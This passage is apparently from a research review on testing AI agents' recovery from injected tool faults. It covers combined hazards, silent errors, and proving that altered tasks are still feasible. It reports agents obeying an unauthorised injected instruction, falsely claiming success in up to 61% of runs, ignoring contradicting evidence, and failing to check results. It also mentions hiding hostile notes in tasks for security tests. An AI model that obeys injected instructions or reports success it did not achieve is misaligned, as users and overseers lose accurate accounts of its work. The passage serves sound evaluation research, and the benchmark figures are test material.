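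Another grader reads the log of tool calls and catches such mistakes. On average, agents mishandled the failed write in 49.7% of runs when it was the only hazard and in 48.9% when all the hazards were present, so the extra problems seem to have had little effect on how agents dealt with the fault. The other hazards became slightly less effective when combined. Agents obeyed the unauthorised instruction in 43.1% of runs when it was alone and 36.5% when combined, and the rate of writes to apps outside the task fell from 24.5% to 17.9%.

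Astra, Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed more tasks with all the hazards than with the unauthorised instruction alone. When Fable read the unauthorised instruction, it acted on it 56% of the time if there was no other hazard and 37% of the time if the others were present. Perhaps several odd messages in one inbox make these models more careful, but Lia and Roy Dipta did not test this explanation.

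They report that the strongest models lose the most, which is true in percentage points. Success rates fell by 46.7 points for the five models that did best in harmless runs and by 24.5 points for the five that did worst. But the best five kept 50% of their original success rate and the worst five kept 44%, so the worst five lost a larger share.

### New failures and false claims of success

Of the failures that the second grader found in the combined runs, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. Another 21.1% appeared in more than one of those runs, so they could not be attributed to any one hazard. One run can contain several failures, so these percentages are not shares of runs.

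Lia and Roy Dipta describe the 18.9% as an upper bound on interaction between hazards. They match runs by attempt number, comparing the first combined attempt with the first attempt for each hazard, and agents vary between attempts. Suppose a hazard causes a certain failure in 80% of attempts at a task, whether or not other hazards are present. Then 20% of the combined runs with that failure would have no match by chance, so the observed figure could arise without any interaction.

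Thirteen of the models attempted every version four times, so the researchers could use the same data to count how often a failure in one single-hazard run does not appear in another attempt at the same version. Only an excess over this baseline would suggest an interaction.

False claims of success rose from 27.4% of harmless runs to 61.4% of combined runs. Most of this rise came from the unauthorised instruction, which alone produced a rate of 59.3%. An agent that sets Michael's password and reports that the job is done has made a false claim, probably without noticing any conflict. The rate also rose because more runs failed. Among failed runs, the share that ended with a claim of success rose from 81% to 88% on average, although for Gemini 3.8 Flash it rose from 51% to 87%.

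### What two faults should do together

Whether a combined result is worse than expected depends on how much the two faults are assumed to overlap in the tasks they break. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without faults, 50 with fault A and 50 with fault B. Each fault alone breaks 30 tasks. If both break the same 30, the agent will complete 50 tasks when the faults occur together. If they break different tasks, it will complete 20. If fault B breaks the same share of the 50 tasks left after fault A as it does of the original 80, the agent will complete about 31.

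Let $p_0$ be the success rate without faults, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ the rates with one fault. The additive expectation subtracts both drops from the clean rate:

$$p_0 - (p_0 - p_A) - (p_0 - p_B) = p_A + p_B - p_0.$$

The multiplicative expectation assumes that each fault leaves the same fraction of successes, with or without the other:

$$p_0 \times \frac{p_A}{p_0} \times \frac{p_B}{p_0} = \frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_0}.$$

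In the example, these give 20 and about 31 tasks. Any result from 20 to 50 is possible even if neither fault makes the other harder to handle, because the faults may break the same tasks or different ones. A result below 20 would mean that, chance aside, on some tasks the agent can handle each fault alone but not both together. Researchers should look for this kind of interaction in a recovery experiment.

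The drops from the four hazards add up to 67.3 points, so the additive expectation is a success rate of about 2%. The multiplicative expectation is 21.4%, and all 16 models exceeded it. The observed rate was 31.3%. Lia and Roy Dipta conclude that the hazards often break the same tasks. Greater caution in the combined runs may also have helped.

The additive expectation can also be impossible. Sol's four drops add up to 125.5 points, but it had only 92.5 points to lose.

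### Five pairs of changes to one tool call

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, combined five pairs of the changes that they had tested separately at medium and heavy severity. Each task is still a single tool call. Two pairs put competing evidence in the tool's output, one alongside confusingly similar tools and the other alongside a request that contradicts itself. Two more combine a runtime fault with a change made before the call. One of these pairs an unavailable service with a changed tool name, and the other pairs inconsistent attempts with missing details in the request. The fifth combines a vaguer tool description with a distracting request. No pair contains two faults that occur during the run, so the results provide little evidence about recovering from one fault while dealing with another.

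The researchers excluded some combinations because almost every model would have scored zero, leaving nothing to compare. They also left out many combinations of output and runtime faults because the two can conflict: an output fault corrupts a returned result, which a runtime fault may replace with an error message. Both reasons are sensible, but the first removes the most damaging combinations, so the average of the remaining five pairs is not an estimate for a typical pair.

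Each pair of changes was tested on 16 cases per model and severity level, for a total of 560 runs at each level across all pairs and the seven models. With both changes applied, success averaged 44.8% at medium severity and 20.0% at heavy. With only the harder change of each pair applied, it averaged 62.1% at medium and 29.2% at heavy.

Zheng and colleagues use this harder change as their main comparison. A combination can easily fall below this standard, because any two obstacles that break different tasks will do more harm together than the worse one does alone. Calculating the other two expectations requires the success rate for the milder change. The average success rate across the two changes was 75.4% at medium severity and 50.7% at heavy, so the rate for the milder change alone must have been 88.7% and 72.2%. The clean rate was 97.9%.

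| | Two medium changes | Two heavy changes | Four hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest one alone | 62.1% | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| Multiplicative expectation | 56.3% | 21.5% | 21.4% |
| Additive expectation | 52.9% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Observed together | 44.8% | 20.0% | 31.3% |

The medium pairs did worse than every expectation. The heavy pairs did worse than the harder change alone, about as badly as the multiplicative expectation, and much better than the additive one. Depending on which expectation they used, a researcher could therefore describe the heavy result as an extra loss, no interaction, or a smaller loss than expected, all from the same four numbers.

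These calculations illustrate the problem but are not a test. They use averages over five pairs and seven models, and the product of two averages is generally not the average of the products. The clean rate comes from the whole benchmark, not from the cases used in the pairs. The single changes had 48 cases per level and the pairs had only 16, so the rates may not describe the same tasks.

With those reservations, the medium result suggests that some pairs of changes cause failures that neither change causes alone. The two pairs with competing evidence in the output had the largest extra losses, and Zheng and colleagues think that noise in the output amplifies an earlier uncertainty about the tool or the request. For example, an agent that isn't sure whether the user wants a route or a travel time gets less help from a response that contains both.

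Agents did better with two of the fault pairs than with the harder fault in each pair alone. Scores were 11.4 points higher when a vaguer tool description was combined with a distracting request at heavy severity, and 7.7 points higher when missing details were combined with inconsistent attempts at medium severity. The researchers don't treat these as real improvements. Among other explanations, they suggest that success was already too low to fall much further, or that the combination made the problem more obvious. With 112 runs per pair at each level, 7.7 points is only about nine runs.

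### Several errors in a longer task

An agent limited to a single tool call cannot repair one problem and then turn to the next. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested agents that had more rounds of work ahead. The agent receives a partly completed plan with the latest tool results, and has to explain what went wrong and write a new plan. The benchmark has 10,626 cases with 14 types of error, such as a missing parameter or a redundant call. Some of the errors come from real runs, and the researchers injected the rest.

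At the first level, the error is in the most recent round. At the second, there are several errors, or an early error has spread to later rounds. A process score out of 100, mostly assigned by another language model, covers the structure of the agent's new plan, the diagnosis and the repair. The completion rate is the share of tasks finished when the new plan goes ahead.

| Model | Process score, recent error | Process score, several or spreading errors | Completion, recent error | Completion, several or spreading errors |
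|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.23 | 66.85 | 94.78% | 94.05% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.24 | 59.20 | 92.61% | 91.84% |
| GPT-4o | 51.45 | 44.74 | 92.21% | 91.50% |

Every model did worse at the second level, but the process score never fell by more than 6.7 points and completion never by more than 1.5. These losses are much smaller than those in the single-call experiment, probably because an agent with enough rounds can repair several errors one after another. One agent took 18 rounds to complete a task that needed six. GPT-4o mini's completion rate fell by only half a point between the levels, but its efficiency score, based on the rounds needed divided by the rounds taken, fell from 36.2 to 30.1. With a tighter limit on rounds, the same extra errors could have reduced its completion rate further.

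Comparing the two levels doesn't isolate the effect of the number of errors, because a case can reach the second level by having more errors or an older one, and the levels contain different cases. A language model also simulates the tools, and it may tolerate mistakes that real software would not. Guan and colleagues could separate the effects of number and age by testing two versions of the same plan, one with a second error added in the same round as the first and one with a single error left in place for more rounds.

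### Identifying more than one cause

An agent may also need to work out which parts of a system have failed. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the source of a failure in a team of agents, in which the agents vote after a session ends. The paper tests it on a simulated clinic where agents plan walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy. The five injected faults include a doctor who misreports the patient's pain, a robot that sends false sensor data and a parent who presses for too many sessions.

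The researchers tested each of the five faults alone, nine of the ten possible pairs, and all five together, with ten trials of each. They counted an answer as correct only if it named every faulty component and no others. For comparison, a single model read the whole session and gave its own answer.

| Model | Agents' vote, one fault | Agents' vote, several faults | Single reader, one fault | Single reader, several faults |
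|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 68% | 29% | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 56% | 16% | 58% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32% | 12% | 30% | 4% |

Some of this fall comes from the scoring, since an answer that names only one of two causes counts as wrong. If the vote found each cause independently at its single-fault rate, it would name every cause in about 43% of the combined trials for DeepSeek, 29% for GPT-OSS 120B and 9% for GPT-OSS 20B. The first two models did worse and the third did slightly better. The comparison is rough because the five faults differ in difficulty, but it shows that the fall alone isn't evidence that one fault hides another. Reporting how many causes each answer named would help.

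The researchers also gave the voting method the number of faulty components, which an operator usually wouldn't know. Its last step selects that many components, choosing those with the most support. When the number is known, a random guess among seven components is right one time in seven for a single fault and one time in 21 for a pair.

These figures come from the full method, in which agents read one another's assessments and ask questions before voting. A simpler version with independent votes did better overall. With DeepSeek, it correctly named the causes in 63.3% of all trials, compared with 42.0% for the full method. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that discussion led agents to blame working components. They still call diagnosing several faults an open challenge.

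An agent can recover from a transient fault by repeating a call, without knowing what caused the fault. It can also correctly identify a dead payment service and still be unable to issue the refund. But a wrong diagnosis matters more when there are several faults, because an agent that fixes the first one may assume that recovery is complete.

### When to use single faults and crossed designs

Single faults are better for finding out which problems an agent can handle. Comparing the faulted run with a paired clean run ties the loss to one cause, and the experimenter can check that a repair exists and that the agent encountered the fault. For example, Astra and Fable lost almost nothing when the failed write was the only fault. A combined run alone would have shown a large loss for both models, and the experimenter could not have told that the failed write contributed little to it.

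Testing single faults can't show how much a fix would help while other problems remain. Zheng and colleagues examined 98 failed cases and found that correcting the main error would have rescued the task in all 48 cases with one error, in 23 of the 28 where the first error had caused others, and in none of the 22 with several independent errors. An experimenter can measure the effect of each fix directly by starting with the combined version and removing one fault at a time.

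To find out whether two faults interact, the experimenter needs a crossed design, which runs the same tasks with neither fault, with each fault alone, and with both. The success rates below for the refund job are invented.

| | Confirmation arrives | Confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|
| Records tool works | 90% | 75% |
| Records tool is down | 88% | 20% |

The additive and multiplicative expectations for both faults are 73.0% and 73.3%, so the observed 20% is a clear interaction under either. The two expectations differ by

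$$\frac{(p_0 - p_A)(p_0 - p_B)}{p_0},$$

which is small when at least one fault does little harm alone. In the heavy pairs above, where both single changes did a lot of harm, the difference was 18 points. An experimenter looking for interactions should therefore start with faults that agents usually handle well one at a time.

Each added fault doubles the number of conditions in a fully crossed design, so four hazards need 16 versions of each task. Lia and Roy Dipta used at most six. Their design can show that the combined loss differs from an expectation, but not which two hazards are responsible. For most purposes, crossing two faults fully is more useful than combining four.

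Interactions also take more runs to measure than single effects. With 100 independent runs in each of the four conditions and success rates near 50%, the 95% interval for the additive interaction is about ±20 percentage points. Using the same tasks in every condition usually narrows the interval, but detecting an interaction of five points would still take a large experiment.

The pairs most worth testing are those where one fault affects the tool the agent needs to repair the other. None of these four studies deliberately includes such a pair, although *ParaRecover*'s randomly added errors may sometimes produce one. Each fault should occur at the same point in the combined run as it does alone. The experimenter should also record whether the agent encountered both faults, because a run in which the agent gives up at the first fault provides evidence only about that fault.

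## Whether the agent can find out that a fault occurred

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $400 invoice from a checking account, or from savings if checking can't cover it. The checking account holds $300, but a fault makes the balance tool return $900. The fault is recoverable because the agent can pay from savings, but it has no reason to do so unless it learns that the balance is wrong. A fault is detectable if some permitted action, such as opening the account statement, would reveal it in time.

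A fault can be recoverable without being detectable, as this one would be if the agent had no way to open the statement. An agent can also detect a fault that it can't recover from, for example when the payment service returns a message that it has closed for good. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) left at least one route to the answer in every faulted task, but they note that an agent cannot directly tell whether a returned value is out of date. The best of their 12 models completed 51.3% of the tasks. Many of the failed tasks succeeded when the agent was given hints about how to recover, so many agents had a route but did not see that they needed it.

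### One false balance in three runs

In each run below, the agent pays from checking and overdraws the account by $100. The statement correctly shows $300.

| When the agent sees the statement | What the agent does | What the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before paying | Opens the statement to find the account number, then pays from checking anyway | It had the evidence and did not use it |
| After paying | Pays, then opens the statement to attach it to an email | It paid without checking, and its next steps show whether it can correct itself |
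| Never | Pays and reports success | It paid without checking, and the run gives no evidence of how it handles a contradiction |

A success rate counts these runs as the same failure, but they need different fixes. The first agent needs to compare its sources, and the other two need to check the balance before they pay.

### Four faults with known contradictions

*SSCBench* (He et al., October 2026) is designed to separate these cases, using the retail and airline tasks of *τ-bench*. It has 120 test cases, 30 for each of four silent faults.

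| Fault | False information | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | A flight reservation's return date is too early | The outbound flight, in the same response |
| Payment source | The payment method has the wrong category | The payment method's identifier, in the same response |
| Item option | An ordered item has the wrong option, such as its color | The product record, once the agent knows which version the customer ordered |
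| Failed update | The tool reports a successful change but changes nothing | The reservation, if the agent reads it again |

Information counts as contradicting a false response only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as that response, concerns the same item and request, and is unaffected by the fault. Together with what the agent already knows about the task and tools, it must also be enough to show that the response is wrong.

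For every case, the researchers recorded a sequence of permitted calls that exposes the contradiction before the agent first uses the false information. The sequence does not have to complete the task, so it proves that the agent can detect the fault but not that the agent can recover from it.

The study tested five models, and each attempted a faulted case only after solving the clean version. This gave 1,191 faulted runs. The main results use each model's first run on each case and cover the 531 runs in which the agent used the affected information.

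Software labelled these runs. To check its labels, three reviewers independently read a sample of 120 transcripts without knowing the model or the software's labels, and a fourth settled every disagreement, even when two of the three agreed. In 111 of the 120 runs, the software matched the final human labels on whether the agent had relied on the error. In 66 of the 70 runs where the timing of the contradiction applied, it matched them on when the contradiction arrived.

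### When the contradiction arrived

In 396 runs (75%), the agent received the contradiction before it first used the false information. It received the contradiction afterwards in 76 runs (14%) and never in 59 (11%).

| Fault | Before | After | Never | Agent relied on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return date | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment source | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Item option | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
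| Failed update | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

(The 58 item-option runs leave out control cases and runs that the researchers could not judge.)

The 75% mostly reflects the choice of faults, because two of the four put the contradiction in the same response as the error. For the other two, the contradiction arrived in time in only 97 of 232 runs (42%). The return-date result is the clearest sign of agents failing to use evidence, since all five models relied on the false date every time even though they could see the outbound flight.

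A single rate can be misleading, as the failed updates show. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and totals, so two of them could be off by one run.

| Model | Before | After | Never | Agent relied on the false success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 | 18 or 19 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 29 |
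| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 26 or 27 of 27 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false success in every run, but it never saw a contradiction that it could have ignored. It failed because it didn't reread the reservation. DeepSeek Flash relied on the false success less often overall, but it saw the unchanged reservation in time in 25 runs and still relied on the false success in 13 or 14 of them. Of the five models, Flash shows the most evidence of disregarding a contradiction about a failed update.

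In the failed-update runs, the agent relied on the error in all 84 runs where it used the information before seeing a contradiction or never saw one, and in 17 of the 57 runs where it saw the contradiction first. The first result is close to automatic, because an agent that has seen only a success message will normally believe it, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure how much seeing the contradiction helped. He and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive because the agent's own calls determine when it sees the contradiction.

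Late evidence often changed what agents said. In 26 of the 27 failed-update runs where the contradiction came afterwards, the agent had stopped endorsing the false success by the end. In the equivalent item-option runs, 20 of 32 agents still endorsed the error. These figures don't measure whether agents repaired any damage they had already done.

### Evidence that the agent never looked for

He and colleagues state that "never" in these tables means the contradiction did not appear in that run, although the recorded sequence of calls shows that it could have. When they found no such sequence for a candidate case, they left the case unresolved rather than calling it undetectable. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) similarly required reviewers to confirm that the agent could reach the evidence in each of its 238 tasks about conflicting information. Reviewers ran the task themselves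 when they were unsure.

So in the 59 "never" runs, the agent failed to check. Whether it should have checked is a separate question, because rereading a record after every successful write requires extra calls, most of which reveal no problem.

An agent may check for evidence of a fault in one run and not in the next. Three of the models attempted cases more than once, and the timing category changed between repetitions in 11 of 89 combinations of model and case. The interface also affects the timing. Removing a cue to reread the reservation reduced the number of runs with timely evidence from 54 of 115 to zero, and increased the number that relied on the error from 76 to all 115. Experimenters therefore have to determine the timing of the evidence from each run's transcript and can't assign it to the fault in advance.

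### An automated judge with the same blind spot

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so He and colleagues tested whether software could find reliance on an error. One of the judges they tested was adapted from the method for diagnosing failed runs in *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). A judge's recall is the share of runs with reliance that it identified.

| When the contradiction arrived | Recall | Exact step of first reliance found |
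|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 93% | 61% |
| After first use | 90% | 48% |
| Never | 9% | 9% |

The published percentages fit groups of 56, 21 and 11 runs, so the 9% is probably one run out of 11. Its 95% interval is wide, about 2% to 38%, but still far below 90%. Recall was probably low because the judge reads the agent's transcript, and a transcript without a contradiction looks like a normal run. The judge had a description of what would contradict the fault, but that didn't help much when the contradiction never appeared.

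The step accuracy may also be low because the original method looks for the first failure from which a run never recovers, which can be a different step from the first use of a false value. The method also assumes that the run failed, which may be why the adapted judge reported reliance in 16 of 30 faulted runs where the reviewers had found none.

All 30 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failed-update runs are in the "never" group, so an experimenter who relied on this judge might miss most of the model's failures and rate it above one that had at least reread the reservation.

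### Putting the evidence in front of the agent

To measure the effect of evidence, the experimenter has to control when it arrives. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did this with services that change silently. In one task, an agent schedules a meeting using a field called "attendees", and the calendar service then renames the field "guests". If the agent uses the old name again, the service accepts the request but stores a meeting with no participants.

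Agents that made such an outdated call and then read back the stored record nearly always corrected it (94 of 97 runs). But those agents chose to check, so they may have been more careful in other ways. The researchers therefore made the service return the stored record after every write. Success across six models rose from 45% to 79%. The agents' choice to check can't explain this gain, because the service returned the record whether or not they asked for it. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the error and did not try again. Those runs are comparable to the first row of the invoice example.

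Where the evidence appears also matters. When Xu and colleagues put the current documentation in the task message, the success rate was 99%, but it was only 54% to 55% when they put the same information in the system prompt or the tool description, even though the agent had it before acting in each case. Experimenters should therefore record where the evidence appeared as well as whether it was in the conversation.

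### Checks that mislead, and agents that know better

Some agents check the wrong thing, and others disregard what they find. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) examined 21 false reports that a file had reached its destination. The agent did not check in only one of them. In four, it mistook the parent directory's total size for the file's, and in six it found nothing at the destination but still reported success. Counting any check as evidence would group these last two kinds of failure together.

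An agent can also check too early to see a fault return. In a test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), a hidden process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. Agents reported success in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test write had worked just before the fault returned. An experimenter who injects a recurring fault should distinguish these agents from agents that never checked.

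An agent may also be able to detect a wrong value without help from its tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) gave 14 models search results with plausible false answers. The models reported the false answer 56.4% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Some reasoning traces contain the correct answer before the agent reports the false one. *SSCBench* doesn't count a model's own knowledge as contradicting evidence, so its "never" runs could include agents that had reason to doubt the error. An agent can also question the impossible values in *ToolMaze*, such as −50°C, without another source.

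Kraishan found that agents recovered almost equally often whether they noticed the fault (55.6%) or not (55.7%). Among runs with the same type of fault, noticing it was associated with better recovery, but the association weakened after also accounting for the model.

### Errors that surface after many steps

Agents' own mistakes often stay hidden longer than an injected fault that is contradicted by something in the same response. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) marked three points in 1,184 failed coding runs by models from 2025. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. The median point after which the annotators saw no successful repair was around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16.

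Even when the first sign of an error appears late, the agent may have been able to detect the error earlier. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed silently at step 2, and GPT-5 built a website in the wrong place. It received no error message until step 23, but it could have found the mistake at step 3 by printing the name of the current folder.

The delay before an error becomes evident varies widely. In desktop tasks, *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 17 steps between an agent's mistake and the first clear evidence of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a median of 5.5 steps from error to symptom, but a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126.

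Hu and colleagues also had agents take over failed runs at different distances from the mistake. Between takeovers at 20 and 25 steps after the mistake, the rate at which GPT-5.5 noticed the problem rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but its task completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. They suggest that the consequences become easier to see while the cause drops out of the agent's limited screenshot history. This is plausible, but GPT-5.5 noticed problems most often at ten steps (32.3%), and fewer cases were available at longer distances.

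### Choosing the injection point

The experimenter can choose which ability to test by choosing when the fault occurs. In the invoice task, a false balance that appears after the agent has opened the statement tests whether the agent compares the two. If the agent would need an extra call to see the statement, the same fault tests whether it checks before paying. If the task requires the agent to open the statement only after the payment, the fault also tests whether the agent corrects a mistake it has already acted on.

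Moving a fault from step 5 to step 20 can change the agent's chance of detecting it, because by step 20 the agent may already have seen the true value. This, rather than the amount of work completed, could explain a difference between early and late faults. Experimenters who compare positions should either keep the timing of this evidence the same or report results separately for runs where the agent saw it before first using the faulty value, afterward, or never.

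Running more cases may not produce enough runs in which the agent sees evidence of the fault. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not see a timely contradiction in any of its 30 failed-update runs, so another 30 might not have helped. To test how such a model handles a contradiction, the experimenter has to deliver one, for example by returning the stored record with each write. If the experiment is meant to test whether the model checks for contradictions, the experimenter should make the evidence available through one further call and record a failure to make that call as an outcome.

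## Checking that the altered task can still be completed

An agent can detect a fault and still fail because the fault has made the task impossible. To rule this out, many experimenters rely on routes they planned in advance, which are good evidence only if they still work after the fault. Zhu and colleagues list the routes through each *ToolMaze* task, *Bench2Robust* specifies which tools can replace one another, and *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives each of its 30 tasks an alternative path.

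Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, propose checking each altered task before any agent attempts it. They developed the method for security tests, in which an experimenter might hide a hostile note in an invoice, but it also suits fault injection. For each task they write a contract, a specification that software can check. It lists the facts and relations that must stay fixed, the edits the experimenter may make, the outcome that completes the task and the acceptable plans.

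Suppose the task is to pay an invoice to payee A. An altered version is valid if it passes four checks.

| Check | What it requires | A change that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The data is complete | Deleting a required field |
| Permitted edit | The change follows the edit rules | Adding an instruction to a protected field |
| Same task | Protected facts, relations and the outcome are unchanged | Replacing payee A with payee B |
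| Feasible | An accepted plan still reaches the original outcome | Disabling every approved payment route |

Disabling only the usual payment route passes all four if the edit rules allow it and a backup route can still pay A. The feasibility check can be written as

$$\text{feasible}(z, z') \iff \text{some plan } \pi \in \Pi, \text{ run on } z', \text{ reaches } Q(z),$$

where $z$ is the original task, $z'$ the altered version, $\Pi$ the set of accepted plans and $Q(z)$ the original definition of success. The goal always comes from the original, so an altered version can't lower the standard.

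### Replay and search on 96 versions

Shahriyar and colleagues tested the contract on 16 small tasks in payments, report delivery, calendar booking and access control. Each task has a main route and an approved backup that leads to the same outcome. They made six versions of each task and, instead of running an agent, replayed a saved solution that uses the main route.

| Version | Number | Saved solution works | Valid |
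|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless note added | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Main route disabled | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Main route renamed | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Both routes disabled | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra recipient accepted | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 96 | 48 | 64 |

Replay was wrong about half of the versions. It rejected 32 valid ones because it repeats the saved calls exactly and can't switch to the backup. For example, a plan that downloads a report and emails it will fail if downloads are disabled, even if an approved link would deliver the same report. An experimenter who kept only the versions that pass replay would be left with tests in which the agent can carry on as before, without having to recover.

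Replay also accepted 16 versions in which the definition of success had changed to allow an extra recipient as well as the original. The saved solution still reaches the original outcome, so replay correctly showed that the task could be completed. But if the scoring software took its goal from the altered version, it could pass an agent that sent the report to someone who shouldn't have it.

The 50% error rate comes from the choice of versions, so it doesn't estimate how often replay misleads in practice.

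Exhaustive search can show whether an altered task can still be completed, because these tasks have a limited number of possible states. Software tries every permitted action from the starting state, then from each resulting state, until it finds no new states. If none of the states meets the original goal, the task can't be completed. The saved solution fails in all 48 versions with a disabled or renamed route, but the search shows that an agent can still complete 32 of them and can't complete the other 16.

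The number of call sequences to search rises quickly with the length of the task. With ten possible calls at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five calls and $10^{20}$ sequences of 20. Merging sequences that lead to the same state reduces the number, but a tool that accepts free text, such as one that sends email, has practically unlimited inputs. An experimenter can instead search a simplified model of the tools, but the result then holds only for that model, which may omit a route that exists in the real system.

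### Which routes count

Whether a fault is recoverable also depends on which ways of completing the task the experimenter accepts. Shahriyar and colleagues judged 192 versions, 12 for each task, under three specifications.

| Specification | Valid versions |
|---|---|
| Only the main route counts | 64 |
| Either route counts | 80 |
| Either route counts, and the recipient is ignored | 128 |

The first two differ on 16 versions in which only the backup remained. The software is identical under both, so they differ only in what they allow the agent to do. A company that forbids sharing reports by link would consider some of these faults unrecoverable, while another might not. Experimenters should therefore publish the accepted routes along with the recovery rate.

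The third specification is deliberately defective. It accepts 48 versions that change or add a recipient because none of the checks protects the recipient. A contract protects only what its author listed as important, and that list is easier to write for an invoice than for an open-ended task.

### Five kinds of proof

Most agent environments are too large to search completely, so experimenters need other evidence.

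| Evidence | What a pass proves | What a failure proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a saved solution | One known plan still works | That plan no longer works | Low, if a solution exists |
| Executing a new solution after the fault | At least one route remains | That attempt did not work | Someone must write a solution for each fault |
| Exhaustive search | A route exists in the model searched | No route exists in that model | High, and often impractical |
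| Success by some model | A route exists, unless the model guessed or exploited the checker | Very little | Many runs, repeated as models improve |
| Human judgment | A person thinks a route exists | A person thinks none does | Reviewers' time, with a risk of error |

A pass is also weak evidence that the task can be completed if the plan breaks the rules or the checker accepts a wrong result. Human reviewers may also judge something other than whether the task can be completed. For example, the annotator who audited missing evidence for Zheng and colleagues could call a case partly recoverable, although the benchmark required the full answer.

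In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) provide data on how well a model's success serves as proof that a task can still be completed. They saved the environment's state just after each of 129 mistakes that agents had made without any injected fault. Before testing other agents on these states, they tried to establish whether each mistake could be corrected. They counted a fix as demonstrated if they had carried it out from the saved state using permitted actions. They counted it as impossible if the environment's code showed that no available operation could produce the corrected state. Checking the code this way can prove as much as a search, without listing every state. They labelled the rest unknown.

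| Label | Mistakes | Corrected in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Fix demonstrated | 57 | 45 |
| Fix proven impossible | 15 | 0 |
| Unknown | 57 | 4 |

In 12 of the 57 cases with a demonstrated fix, no agent corrected the mistake. Each case had about 40 or more runs by 10 to 12 models, and in a quarter of those runs the agent received guidance on how to repair the mistake. Treating failure by every model as proof of impossibility would therefore have wrongly excluded 21% of the 57 cases. If an experimenter had instead excluded every case where it was unknown whether the mistake could be fixed, they would have lost at least four that agents could correct.

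In all 20 of *Incident-Arena*'s server-repair tasks, a scripted fix passed and doing nothing failed. In one task, which involves a fault in the service that puts messages in order, nine of the ten model configurations failed all 135 of their runs, and GPT-6 Sol passed two of its 15. Without those two passes, the models' results would have suggested that the task was impossible, even though the scripted fix had passed.

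A correction demonstrated in *SecondChance* doesn't prove that the agent can complete the whole task. For example, an agent may restore a customer's phone settings too late to meet the original request. To show that a fault is recoverable, experimenters have to run the solution to the end of the task and confirm that it passes the original checks.

Executing a new solution after the fault is the best choice for most recovery experiments. A successful run proves that the task can still be completed without requiring a complete model of the environment, and the experimenter has to write the solution only once for each combination of task and fault. If the solution fails, the case should remain classified as unknown until someone proves that the task is impossible.

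### Starting from the state the fault leaves

Shahriyar and colleagues alter a task before it begins, but most recovery experiments inject the fault partway through a run. The proof must then start from the state that the fault leaves. It must also use the same tools and permissions as the agent, within the steps the agent has left. If $s$ is that state and $k$ the number of remaining steps, then

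$$\text{recoverable}(s, k) \iff \text{some permitted sequence of at most } k \text{ actions from } s \text{ reaches the original goal}.$$

Suppose a refund goes through but its confirmation is lost. The saved solution passes in a fresh copy of the task, where it issues one refund and sends the email. The same calls fail if they start from the state after the fault, because they refund the customer a second time. The task is still recoverable if the agent can check the payment records and then send the email, but replaying the solution from a fresh copy doesn't test whether it can.

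Whether the agent can still complete the task also depends on its permissions and how many steps it has left. Sah and colleagues created a half-finished software release with a lock file. A script with administrator access could repair the release by deleting that file, but this wouldn't prove that an agent without that access could repair it. An agent with five steps left can't recover from a fault that takes six steps to repair.

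The state also includes the agent's own earlier work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests whether a correct patch still works after a coding agent's edits, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Software cuts each recorded run at every step, applies the known correct patch to the agent's files and reruns the tests. When the repaired files had to pass the tests, 7.6% of cases counted as recoverable. The figure would have been 47.6% if the patch only had to apply.

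Passing the looser rule doesn't prove the task was recoverable, because a patch can apply cleanly to files that still fail the tests. But the strict rule probably misses some recoverable cases, since an agent could undo its own conflicting edits before applying the fix. Failing either rule shows only that one particular repair didn't work when replayed.

Moving a fault to another step can also make it unrecoverable, so the experimenter should prove again at each injection point that the task can still be completed. In 30 recorded runs, Dokme and colleagues looked for the step at which each mistake became impossible to correct. They could identify that step exactly in nine cases, and each time it was the mistaken action itself, so even an immediate check would have come too late. Another 14 mistakes were still correctable at the end of the run.

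### What a replay may fail to reproduce

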